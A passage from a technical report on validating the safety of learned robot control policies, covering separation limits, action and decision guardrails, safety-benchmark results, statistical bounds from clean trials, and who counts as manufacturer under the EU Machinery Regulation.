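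2. Safety functions can always hold the robot within those limits or bring it to a harmless stop.
3. Nothing that the policy does can disable or undermine those functions.
4. So the cell is safe whatever the policy does.

The argument still holds after many of the changes that make test results obsolete. In the earlier example, a wrong statistics file sped the arm up from 0.16 to 0.40 metres a second. The separation distance of 1.86 metres is based on a speed of 1.0 metres a second, so the error would spoil the packing without bringing the arm any closer to a person than planned. The integrator could also fine-tune the weights, compress them or swap them for a newer release without repeating the safety calculation, as long as the gripper, the loads and the limits stayed the same.

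This view also divides responsibility clearly. The robot maker shows that the safety functions reach their performance level, the integrator shows that the limits suit the cell, and the operator leaves the settings alone. The developer who published the weights doesn't have to demonstrate anything. On this view, it makes sense for a developer to tell users to add an emergency stop and enforced limits, as the uploader of the YAM fine-tune did. But if one of the premises is false, somebody needs to know how the policy behaves.

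### Harm within the limits

The box cutter is a counterexample to the claim that limits on speed, force and space are enough. ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force, to roughly 180 newtons per square centimetre for a clamped forearm muscle and twice that for a brief impact. If 10 millimetres of blade touch the skin along an edge 0.02 millimetres wide, the contact area is 0.002 square centimetres and the permissible impact force is 0.72 newtons. The formula above then allows a speed of less than 3 millimetres per second. The limits come from blunt contact, so the formula isn't really valid for a blade, but the result shows that limiting an arm's impact on a forearm to 320 newtons does little to protect anyone from an edge.

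The formula also has no term for temperature, so an arm that gently sets a hot bolt against someone's wrist stays within every limit.

The arm can drop a heavy load, and a heavy load can also lengthen braking. A 5-kilogram item that slides off a table 0.9 metres high lands with about 44 joules of energy, and it can hit a worker's foot even if the robot is not nearby. If the policy picks up something much heavier than the integrator planned for, and the braking time doubles to 0.6 seconds, the required distance grows from 1.86 to 2.49 metres, but the scanner would still react at 1.86 metres. The policy would have weakened the safety function by its choice of object, without interfering with the function's software or wiring, which also contradicts the third premise.

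Other dangerous actions involve no unusual force or object. The arm might pass a cutter to a worker blade-first, or put a leaking bottle of drain cleaner into a box the worker is about to reach into. Limiting the arm's speed would not prevent either action.

A machinery engineer could fairly answer that a proper risk assessment would have caught all this. The integrator should have kept cutters off the table, chosen a gripper that could not hold one, and calculated braking for the heaviest thing within reach. For a packing cell this is probably the best solution, and it needs no AI. It works by narrowing what the robot can do, though, and customers buy these policies partly because one robot can handle many objects. The wider the range of tasks, the less the integrator can say in advance about what will be in the gripper. The integrator then has to ask how the policy chooses and grasps objects,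 and may need the developer's help to answer. (How often policies behave dangerously in tests is a matter for the next section.)

### When stopping is dangerous

An arm bolted to a table usually has brakes that hold it in place when it loses power. But stopping can still leave a hazard. The arm may keep someone's hand trapped, or it may stop with a cutter held out over the table at elbow height.

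Cutting the power can be the most dangerous thing to do to a robot that balances on two legs. Agility Robotics, an American company, learned this with its humanoid Digit. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company then added a safety controller outside the robot, which created a new hazard because the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller.

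Agility then moved the safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. According to a company release on Business Wire, the onboard controller's functions are rated at performance level d. Agility did not consider these measures sufficient to protect people nearby, and kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

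A controlled stop also makes the safety layer less independent of the motion control. To stop without falling, a walking robot needs its motors, balance sensors and balance software to keep working during the stop. If that software fails, the safety controller may correctly command a stop that the robot cannot carry out. So whoever validates the stop must also validate at least part of the motion control, and that part may be a learned model.

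The separation formula has no term for a fall. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about 1.7 metres away if it falls, even if it was standing still when it lost its balance. An integrator who used an open humanoid model such as GR00T to control a walking robot could not remove this risk by setting a lower walking speed.

### Guardrails that judge the action

If physical limits do not account for the cutter, another layer could check what the robot is about to do. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for such a layer in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They distinguish action safety, such as avoiding collisions, from decision safety, meaning whether an action is appropriate in context. A physical filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous, and a model that could is too slow to prevent a collision. A third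 category, human-centred safety, covers whether people find the robot predictable and trust it to the right degree.

One proposed design has monitors that track perception, planning and control and report estimates of risk. A "decision gate" can reject a plan and request either a new one or clarification from a person. An "action gate" then checks each motor command and alters it if necessary. Every command must pass through the gates, which should share neither weights nor training objectives with the model they supervise.

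The main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand, which is also dangerous. In the proposed design, the monitor turns the hazard into a region around the child that the robot must not enter. The action gate keeps 1.0 metre of clearance, rather than the 0.3 metres needed just to avoid a collision, slows the robot and sends it to a counter farther away. The decision gate rejects the plan only if this is impossible.

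Kim and colleagues support their case with argument and worked examples, and do not measure how often such gates catch dangerous actions. They acknowledge that a gate that can recognize hazards such as knives will probably be a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data), and may have been trained on the same data as the policy. If that data included few pictures of box cutters, both may miss the same one. Such a gate can also be slow, so they suggest that the action gate make the robot move more cautiously while waiting for its result.

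The packing cell is harder to gate because a VLA such as π0 outputs joint targets rather than a plan that a gate could check. The gate would have to infer from the images and the next chunk of actions that the gripper is heading for the cutter before it gets there. A gate that caught 99 of every 100 dangerous grasps would be valuable, but nobody could assign it a performance level on that evidence, so the integrator would still need to keep cutters away from the arm.

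### AI inside the safety function

A narrower proposal is to use AI only to detect people and leave the response to simple, separate logic. NVIDIA's platform for this is called Halos for Robotics. Its computing module contains a "safety island", a small processor that is physically isolated from the main chip and has its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of safety integrity level (SIL) 3 on the scale of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. SIL 3 covers about the same failure rates as performance level e.

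In one design, cameras around the building follow people and vehicles, and a monitor checks the pictures for blocked lenses, lost connections or conditions unlike those in the training data. Another component combines the views and discards reports that arrive too late. The safety island then applies fixed rules and can slow the robot, stop it, or temporarily switch off its onboard safety function when the area appears clear. NVIDIA illustrates this with an automatic forklift whose sensors wrongly detect trailer walls as obstacles. While the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's onboard safety function. It switches the function back on when someone enters the area or the monitor detects a problem with the pictures. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

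Because the processor is isolated, a crash in the AI software need not disable the stop function. But the SIL rating applies to hardware, and is little evidence that the network will recognise a worker crouching behind a pallet. If the network misses that worker in an image that looks normal, the monitor may not flag a problem, and the safety island will correctly apply its rules to false information. This is worse than a missed detection by an ordinary add-on sensor, because the forklift's own protection is muted at the time.

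Even so, detecting people is a far better candidate for a safety function than general robot control. An engineer can specify it, for example as finding any person within three metres in less than 0.1 seconds. Testers can then count misses against that specification, including in poor light and with people in unusual postures. The results don't depend on the robot's task. A packing policy has no comparable specification. A learned component might therefore perform part of a safety function, but the evidence would have to cover that component and its sensors. A developer's success rates for an open robot policy would not provide that evidence.

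Standards for using AI in safety functions are still being developed. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, describes methods but sets no requirements. NVIDIA describes its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, as "upcoming". Agility Robotics, a contributor, wants the specification to cover measured performance, including the detection of AI failures, as well as monitoring after deployment for models that get worse or meet unforeseen conditions. NVIDIA leads the work on TS 22440 and also runs a laboratory that inspects whether customers have integrated its platform correctly, though separate certification bodies make the final decision. NVIDIA's experts know the technology well, but the company also benefits if the standard suits its products.

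### A humanoid without a cage

Agility is now trying to move its robots out from behind the barriers. It unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down if necessary. Sitting helps because a seated robot has much less far to fall if it loses power. The detection functions run on NVIDIA's platform. Agility calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance. This resembles separation monitoring more than the close work in the packing cell.

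Agility has a strong commercial reason to succeed. Its chief business officer told the reporter that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls of 10 by 20 feet. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but its earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are useful evidence about balance and mechanical reliability but very weak evidence about whether Digit 5 will detect a person in time. Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines.

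No finished ISO standard covers such robots specifically. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft under review in June 2026. It concerns industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Like Part 1 of the standard for robot arms, it excludes the hazards of dangerous loads. A second part, on integration, has yet to follow. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work, the project began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around the middle of 2028.

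China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. They also set a target of 90% success for grasping rigid objects with one arm, which measures usefulness more than safety. The speed limit would slightly shorten the separation distance, but it does not address the danger from a robot that falls over or picks up a blade.

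## What tests of a policy can establish about harm

Even with scanners and speed limits, some dangers depend on what the policy does, such as whether the packing arm reaches for the box cutter. If the integrator cannot keep cutters off the table, it needs to know how often the arm would pick one up, and the obvious way to find out is to run the arm and count. Developers already run many trials, but they mostly count completed tasks. In 2026 several research groups also counted dangerous movements, and found that a high success rate does not reliably indicate that such movements are rare.

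### Successful and unsafe in the same attempt

A standard benchmark checks only the end state, so an arm that slams a bottle into the shelf gets the same score as one that places it gently. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks of two simulated benchmarks unchanged and adds a score for how the robot reaches that state. It covers 24 released policies, with 18 tested on the tabletop tasks of LIBERO, nine in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa-365, and three of these on both.

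An attempt counts as unsafe if it breaks any rule that applies to the task. There are eight kinds of rule. Three cap contact forces at 200 newtons, and the others concern moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, tilting a held object beyond 15 degrees, letting it slip, overloading a joint, and the arm hitting itself. Putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, so the tilt rule does not apply there. For a force cap, the benchmark computes a margin

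$$\rho = \min_t\,(200 - F_t)$$

where $F_t$ is the contact force in newtons at step $t$. A negative margin makes the attempt unsafe, and its size distinguishes a contact of 201 newtons from one of 500.

| Policy | Benchmark | Success | Attempts with no violation | Successful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% |
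| π0.5 | LIBERO | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa-365 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

VLA-Adapter had the best safety score on LIBERO, but it still broke a rule in 18% of attempts. In the kitchen tests, the share of successes that were unsafe ranged from 38% to 56% across policies. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first of nine policies there for success but sixth for safety. Failed attempts broke a rule 58% of the time, compared with 22% for successful ones. Force violations usually lasted only a few control steps and gave little warning, so a monitor that responds only once the force rises would have almost no time to react.

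A policy can break a rule without doing anything that would injure a person. For example, it can break one by nudging a salt shaker 6 millimetres, and the simulated scenes contain no people. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a rule, so the task or the threshold may be at fault rather than the policies. The force rule is too lenient to protect a person's hand, because it permits 200 newtons, while the ISO/TS 15066 limit for a clamped hand is 140. The ranking of policies mostly stayed the same under moderate changes to the thresholds, but the absolute rates depend on the thresholds Fan and colleagues chose.

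They also tried to make one policy, π0.5, safer. They built 607 pairs from 1,600 attempts by the policy, each with a safe success and an unsafe success from the same starting position, and trained it to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, so about one in eleven still broke a rule. The success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training on ordinary success labels could not have produced this improvement in safety, because both attempts in each pair succeeded.

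### Hands in the way

To learn what a policy does near people, a tester has to put people, or something like them, in the scene. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation, using human figures and hands that hold objects in the robot's path. They fine-tuned eight VLAs, including OpenVLA, π0.5 and two versions of GR00T, on up to 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Any violation of a safety constraint, such as a collision, ended the attempt and counted as a failure.

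π0.5 did best overall. On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, with unfamiliar objects and hand postures, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and OpenVLA in none. It would be wrong to read the other 48.7% as a harm rate, though. π0.5 collided in 10.0% of attempts, and in the remaining 38.7% it failed without hitting anything. Policies often halted, wavered until time ran out, or carefully picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner that received the exact positions of everything in the scene succeeded in 87% of attempts and never collided, so most of the tasks were feasible.

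Increasing the number of safe demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task reduced π0.5's collision rate only from 12.7% to 10.0%. Under the benchmark's usual protocol, each figure would rest on about 150 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On an easier set of tasks, rearranging the objects on the table raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%. Success barely changed (58.0% to 56.3%), so an integrator that tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in collisions.

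### Doing the wrong thing competently

Counting collisions would not detect the harm when a robot arm smoothly hands a knife to a baby. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of harm in *HazardArena*, using pairs of tasks that need the same movements but differ in meaning. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. They fine-tuned four policies (π0, OpenVLA-OFT, NORA and VLA-Adapter) on safe tasks only, then tested them on ten such pairs.

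*HazardArena* counts carrying out the dangerous version of a task as unsafe and records three stages of it. The robot first approaches the relevant object, then "commits" by reaching a position from which the harm is imminent, and may then complete the act. The commit stage matters because a robot can look safe when it is only too clumsy to finish. π0 inserted the object into the socket in 44% of attempts but reached the commit stage in 80%. Poor aim probably explains much of the difference.

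As training made the policies better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0 averaged 36% success on safe tasks and 33% on their dangerous counterparts. The pattern held on a physical Franka arm, where π0 completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones, with 100 trials per instruction. These trials used harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin and a disconnected power strip.

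Chen and colleagues then tried two safeguards. One was a decision gate, an external vision-language model that processed the scene and the instruction and could make the robot hold still. It caught an average of 77% of dangerous scenes across seven categories and wrongly blocked 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the property-damage scenes, such as throwing away a wallet. Each query took about three seconds.

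The other safeguard added refusal examples to the training data, in which the arm starts to approach and then returns to its home position. On the physical robot, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, or two in 500 trials, and average success on the safe tasks did not fall. This is the most encouraging safeguard result in the three benchmarks. However, the refusal examples came from the same scenario templates as the test. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions look alike, such as handing something to a baby.

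These tests also differ from the packing cell because their instructions describe the dangerous act, as in "put the fork in the socket". In the packing cell, the instruction will be something like "pack the items on the table", and the danger will come from a cutter lying among the items. A policy that has learned to refuse dangerous instructions may have learned nothing about cutters that no instruction mentions.

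### What the simulator leaves out

The physics engine in *SafeVLA-Bench* resolves contact once per time step, which smooths out a short, hard knock. Fan and colleagues warn that the knock's recorded size is therefore partly an artefact, and it's hard to say whether real forces would be higher or lower overall. *LIBERO-Safety* leaves out hardware delays and, perhaps more seriously, the unpredictable behaviour of real people. Its simulated hands follow software-generated paths, whereas a packer may reach across the robot's arm because a box is about to fall.

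Tests on hardware automatically include many of the effects that *X2Real* (2026) lists: sensor noise, contact dynamics, control delays and differences between individual machines. Fan and colleagues ran a pilot on an SO-101, a cheap hobby arm, and judged from video whether it broke two kinds of rule. Four of 26 successful attempts were unsafe, so unsafe successes also happen outside simulation, but 26 attempts are far too few to estimate a rate.

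Simulators may rank policies correctly. NVIDIA reports that the order of policies on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlates strongly with their order in RoboArena, which uses real robots. That supports using simulation to choose between policies, but it doesn't show that simulated collision rates match real ones. Even if a simulator ranks policies perfectly, a policy with a 10% collision rate in simulation could have a very different rate beside a real conveyor.

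### Trials across many laboratories

In RoboArena, laboratories test policies on their own copies of one research set-up, a Franka arm with a standard gripper and cameras. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, held at seven universities. An evaluator sets up a scene and task of their choice, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and says which was better. The round covered seven policies and 612 such comparisons. Evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. By July 2026 the collection had grown to 10,783 attempts, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

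In its first round, this design ranked policies more accurately than a conventional evaluation at one site, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Its statistics have some weaknesses. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that RoboArena reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. Some teams later failed to complete their assigned evaluations, according to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, and the leaderboard now flags models with few trials.

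Later projects added more robots. *RoboDojo* (2026) runs each policy 180 times, with ten attempts at each of 18 tasks on three kinds of robot. The largest project so far, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. It tested five VLAs and three general AI models in 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. Without training for the task, no system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 averaged 93.6% on a pair of YAM arms, though no policy completed any task on a humanoid.

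RoboArena's results don't give a rate of harm. Its evaluators score progress and preference, not harm. Before a policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator who can intervene quickly tries it out, mainly to protect the robot, so the other evaluators never see the most reckless policies. This precaution is sensible, but it means the published trials provide little evidence of how often new policies act dangerously.

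*RoboColosseum* comes closer to recording danger, but its success rate doesn't separate dangerous attempts from other failures. Evaluators may stop an attempt that could damage the robot or the objects, and the attempt then counts as a failure with no progress. They stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 on a drawer task after one attempt and GR00T N1.7 on a microwave task after nine, and scored all the remaining attempts as zero. LingBot-VLA v2 also scored zero at putting a marker in a holder, where it made no progress in 25 attempts. Only a footnote shows that the zero on the drawer task came from evaluators stopping the robot.

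### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester does count harmful events and finds none. If the true chance of harm in each trial is $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

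The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that recommends this bound for robot trials, gives a bound of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. The bound works out as follows for a cell that packs 2,000 boxes in a shift, with each box counted as a trial.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate per trial | Average events per shift at that rate |
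|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 278 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 116 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.6 |

A thousand trials without an incident, which is more than most integrators would run, is still compatible with six harmful events per shift. The true rate could also be zero, but a thousand trials are too few to distinguish the two. The same arithmetic applies to the refusal training in *HazardArena*. The physical arm never handed the dangerous object to the mannequin in 100 trials, but the rate could still be as high as 3%.

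Even an ordinary success count gives only an uncertain estimate of the long-run success rate. With three failures in 100 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 7.6%, so the integrator's 97 successes don't show that the cell will succeed at least 95% of the time. For single tasks in its benchmark, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty after ten attempts at about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

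Showing by testing alone that a safety function meets performance level d, with fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years of continuous running. Running 340 identical cells for one year would give the same total, but only if nobody changed the policy or the cells during that year. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Even if Agility's humanoids had no dangerous failures in their 65,000 hours at customers' sites, that would establish only that the failure rate is below about one in 22,000 hours.

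Machinery engineers avoid such tests by calculating a machine's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Nobody has such figures for the parts of a neural network, so evidence about a policy's safety has to come almost entirely from trials.

### Staging the dangerous scene

A tester can create dangerous situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur in ordinary trials. Suppose one box in 200 has a cutter among the goods. A thousand ordinary trials would then include about five with a cutter. If the arm left it alone all five times, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of grabbing a cutter when one is present would be 45%, which is too loose to be of much use.

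If the integrator instead puts a (blunted) cutter on the table in each of 300 trials, and the arm never touches it, the bound is 1%. Multiplying that by one in 200 gives at most 0.005% per box, or one grab in ten shifts. For this hazard, 300 staged trials give the same bound as 60,000 ordinary ones. *Physical AI* likewise asks that claims about rare events come with exposure counts, meaning how often the robot faced the hazard.

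The gain depends on information from outside the test. The warehouse company has to supply the figure of one in 200, which it may never have measured. The staged cutters must also resemble the real ones, lying half under a bag with the blade out. Testers can stage only the hazards they think of, so ordinary running remains useful for finding others.

It's also easy to count staged trials wrongly. If the integrator uses the same ten cutters for all 300 trials, the evidence covers only ten cutters. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* explains that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. Even if all ten cutters cause no trouble, up to about a quarter of other cutters still could. Trials in one long run are not independent either. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory jobs, recommends treating each run as the unit,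 or at least allowing for the dependence, because every job starts in the state the last one left. If the camera slips at nine o'clock during a shift of 2,000 trials, the shift is closer to one bad trial than to 2,000 separate ones.

The bound also assumes that the test conditions are a fair sample of the conditions in use. It therefore does not hold when someone deliberately alters what the cameras see in order to cause harm, because an attacker picks the cases where the policy fails. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that such attacks are possible.

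### Trials from other sites and other fine-tunes

The packing cell's integrator might hope to borrow trials. The developer has 10,000 clean ones, say, and the integrator adds 100 in the cell. If these were 10,100 trials of the same thing, the bound would be 0.03%. But the developer's trials have their own rate of harm $p_1$, and the cell has another, $p_2$. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ trials, the chance that all of them are clean is roughly $e^{-(n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2)}$, so the trials establish only that

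$$n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2 \lesssim 3$$

The developer's rate could be practically zero, and $p_2$ could then be as high as $3/n_2$. With 100 trials in the cell, that upper limit is 3%, a hundred times the pooled figure, and more trials at the developer's site would not reduce it.

The two rates are probably related, since most of the learned numbers are the same, but somebody has to measure how closely, and the evidence on task success is discouraging. In *RoboColosseum*, π0.5 ranked last of five VLAs on the Franka arm before fine-tuning for the tasks and first afterwards. The fine-tuned versions of GR00T N1.7 averaged 82.4% on the SO-101, but on the YAM arms evaluators stopped the policy made from the same base model after nine attempts. Nguyen and colleagues note that the tasks differed between robots and between the two stages, so these results can't be attributed entirely to the robot or the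 fine-tuning. An integrator who borrows trials faces the same mixture of differences.

Statisticians can combine evidence of unequal quality when they know how the sources are related. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) supplements a few real trials with many simulated ones, assuming that the real environments are independent draws from a single distribution. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one such method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but does not reduce it when they are unrelated. Rare harm is the hardest case for these methods because there are hardly any real events to compare with the simulated ones.

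### What the developer can show, and what the cell has to show

A developer's tests are well suited to comparisons. Using the same scenes and robot, a developer can show that one checkpoint collides less often than another, or that refusal training cut dangerous completions from 39.6% to 0.4%. The developer can also run thousands of simulated scenes containing knives and hands, more than an integrator with one robot cell could manage.

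A developer's tests are more useful to an integrator when they reveal dangerous behaviour than when they don't. If the developer once saw its arm swing a knife past a person's hand, the integrator knows the policy can do this and has a reason to recreate the situation in its own tests. If the developer saw nothing dangerous, but used a different gripper and different weights, its results can't rule out the same behaviour on the integrator's robot. A developer can therefore confidently tell all its users what dangerous behaviour it observed, but not that the model is safe near people.

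Establishing the rate of harm in the packing cell requires trials in that cell, or in a faithful copy of it, with the final weights, gripper, cameras and controller settings. Such trials are needed to find out how often the arm reaches for a cutter, how it moves when a packer's hand is in the box, and how hard the gripper presses on a finger. The integrator can run them, but the warehouse company must tell it how often each situation arises, and the integrator must repeat the relevant trials after any further fine-tuning. For a hazard it has anticipated, the integrator might then be able to claim a rate between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand boxes. If severed tendons must be rarer than that, a safety function or a table without cutters must provide the remaining reduction in risk.

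## Who counts as the manufacturer under machinery rules

Being well placed to run trials in the packing cell doesn't oblige the integrator to run any. In the European Union, whoever counts as a machine's manufacturer must show that the machine is safe before anyone uses it. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Under its definitions, a warehouse company can become a manufacturer even if it sells nothing. The developer of a robot control model may not count as one, even if the model controls ten thousand robots.

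### Machines, incomplete machines and safety components

Machinery means an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves under power, joined together for a specific application. The packing cell qualifies, and so does an assembly "missing only the uploading of the software intended for the specific application" that its manufacturer foresaw. The European Union indicates in the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, that the manufacturer's assessment must cover that software too. So a firm that sells a finished packing cell with an empty computer and a download link can't leave the policy out of its assessment.

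Partly completed machinery is an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself and whose only purpose is to become part of another machine. An industrial arm sold without a gripper or a task is a typical example.

A safety component is a physical or digital component, including software, that is designed or intended to perform a safety function and is placed on the market independently. Its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A light curtain meets this definition, and so would a separately sold program that detects people and stops a robot.

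These rules apply whenever a firm supplies a product as part of its business, even if it gives the product away. A university group that posts its work for other researchers could argue that its activity isn't commercial. That argument would be harder to make for a company that gives models away to help sell its chips or cloud services.

The Regulation excludes machines specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A purpose-built test rig could qualify. A standard industrial arm in a laboratory is a weaker case, because it was not specially designed for research. The packing cell could not qualify, even if the integrator called its first months in the warehouse a pilot study.

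### What a manufacturer must do

A manufacturer is anyone who makes a product covered by the Regulation, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name. Anyone who makes such a product and puts it into service for their own use also counts. Article 10 sets out the manufacturer's duties for complete machines, and Article 11 covers partly completed ones.

| Duty | Complete machine (Article 10) | Partly completed machine (Article 11) |
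|---|---|---|
| Design | Meet the essential health and safety requirements of Annex III | Meet those that are relevant before incorporation |
| Evidence | Risk assessment and technical file | Risk assessment and technical file |
| Conformity assessment | Required | None |
| Signed statement | EU declaration of conformity, with CE marking | EU declaration of incorporation, without CE marking |
| Document for the next party | Instructions for use | Assembly instructions |
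| Record keeping | At least 10 years | At least 10 years |
| If the product doesn't comply | Correct, withdraw or recall it | Correct, withdraw or recall it |

The declaration of incorporation lists the essential requirements that the arm already meets. It also states that nobody may put the arm into service until someone has declared the final machine in conformity. The assembly instructions must set out the conditions for safe incorporation, the essential characteristics of tools that may be fitted, and warnings about misuse known from experience. These instructions give the next firm the information it needs to finish the job safely. A good model card could do the same for a policy, but the robot maker, unlike the model's developer, is required to supply this information.

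### The packing-cell integrator

The integrator buys an arm with a declaration of incorporation, adds the gripper, cameras, scanner and the weights of a downloaded policy, and sells the resulting cell under its own name. The integrator is therefore the manufacturer of the whole cell, including the policy.

The integrator's risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Union defines as misuse that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Leaving a box cutter on a packing table is clearly such behaviour. The integrator can't dismiss the hazard by writing in the manual that the table must be clear, because the Regulation uses the same order of priority as ISO 12100, with warnings last.

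Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, and that nothing the machine holds fall or be ejected. Taken literally, this is a strict standard for a policy that drops things, but the law softens it in two ways. The control system includes the safety functions, so a policy error that they make harmless need not count as a hazardous situation. Annex III also allows for objectives that a manufacturer may be unable to meet given the state of the art, in which case the design must come as close as possible. Nobody has yet had to decide under this Regulation how close is enough for a learned policy.

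Under Annex IV, the technical file includes drawings, the risk assessment, test reports, the instructions and the arm's declaration of incorporation. If sensor data control the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, its data, and how its makers developed, tested and validated it. An integrator that relies on the policy to leave cutters alone seems to need such a description. The integrator can describe its own 300 demonstrations, but it doesn't know what was in the developer's training data.

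Authorities may also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as written in a programming language and understandable to humans. The model's four billion learned parameters don't fit this definition, so an authority could obtain the code that runs the model and still learn very little about why the arm picked up a blade.

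A packing cell isn't on Annex I's list of machines that need a special assessment procedure, so no outside body has to check the cell. The integrator assesses its own work and takes responsibility for compliance by signing the declaration of conformity.

### An employer that builds its own cell

Suppose the warehouse company buys the arm and gripper itself, and its own engineers fine-tune the weights. It never sells the cell, so it places nothing on the market, but it is still the manufacturer because it made the machine and put it into service for its own use. The European Union states in the recitals that such a manufacturer must fulfil all the related obligations before the machine goes into service.

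With a coding agent's help, a small team can connect an open robot policy to an arm in an afternoon. The team must then carry out a risk assessment, compile a technical file, draw up a declaration of conformity and affix a CE marking, even if the machine will only be used in-house. This may surprise companies that think of robot learning as an internal software project. The company also has duties as an employer, whether it built the machine or bought it.

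When a company hires outside help, it can be unclear who the manufacturer is. If a consultant installs the policy for a daily fee while the company chooses the parts and directs the work, either might claim that the other made the machine. It would help to settle this in the contract, although a contract can't make someone the manufacturer if they don't fit the legal definition.

### A robot maker that ships a policy

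A robot maker that preloads an open policy on an arm could have the duties of either Article 10 or Article 11, depending on what it supplies with the arm. If it supplies the arm, gripper, cameras and policy as a system for packing boxes, it is the manufacturer of a complete machine and must validate the policy as part of that machine. If it supplies only an arm with the policy on its computer, the product is probably still partly completed machinery. The technical file and assembly instructions would then have to cover the policy, at least where it affects requirements that the maker can meet before the arm is built into a larger machine.

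General-purpose robots fit this scheme badly. The recitals explain a specific application as "the well-defined operations for which the product is designed", but someone who sells a robot that follows any written instruction has defined few operations. The maker could argue that the robot stays incomplete until a buyer gives it a job. A buyer who typed "pack the items on the table" would then become the manufacturer, which seems odd. A market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces these rules, could answer that a robot with hands, cameras and a working policy can clearly perform applications as delivered, and that its maker should have assessed the foreseeable ones.

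The rule on machines missing only their software applies if the maker names the policy that buyers should install, but not if the buyer picks a policy that the maker never considered.

### Swapping the policy after handover

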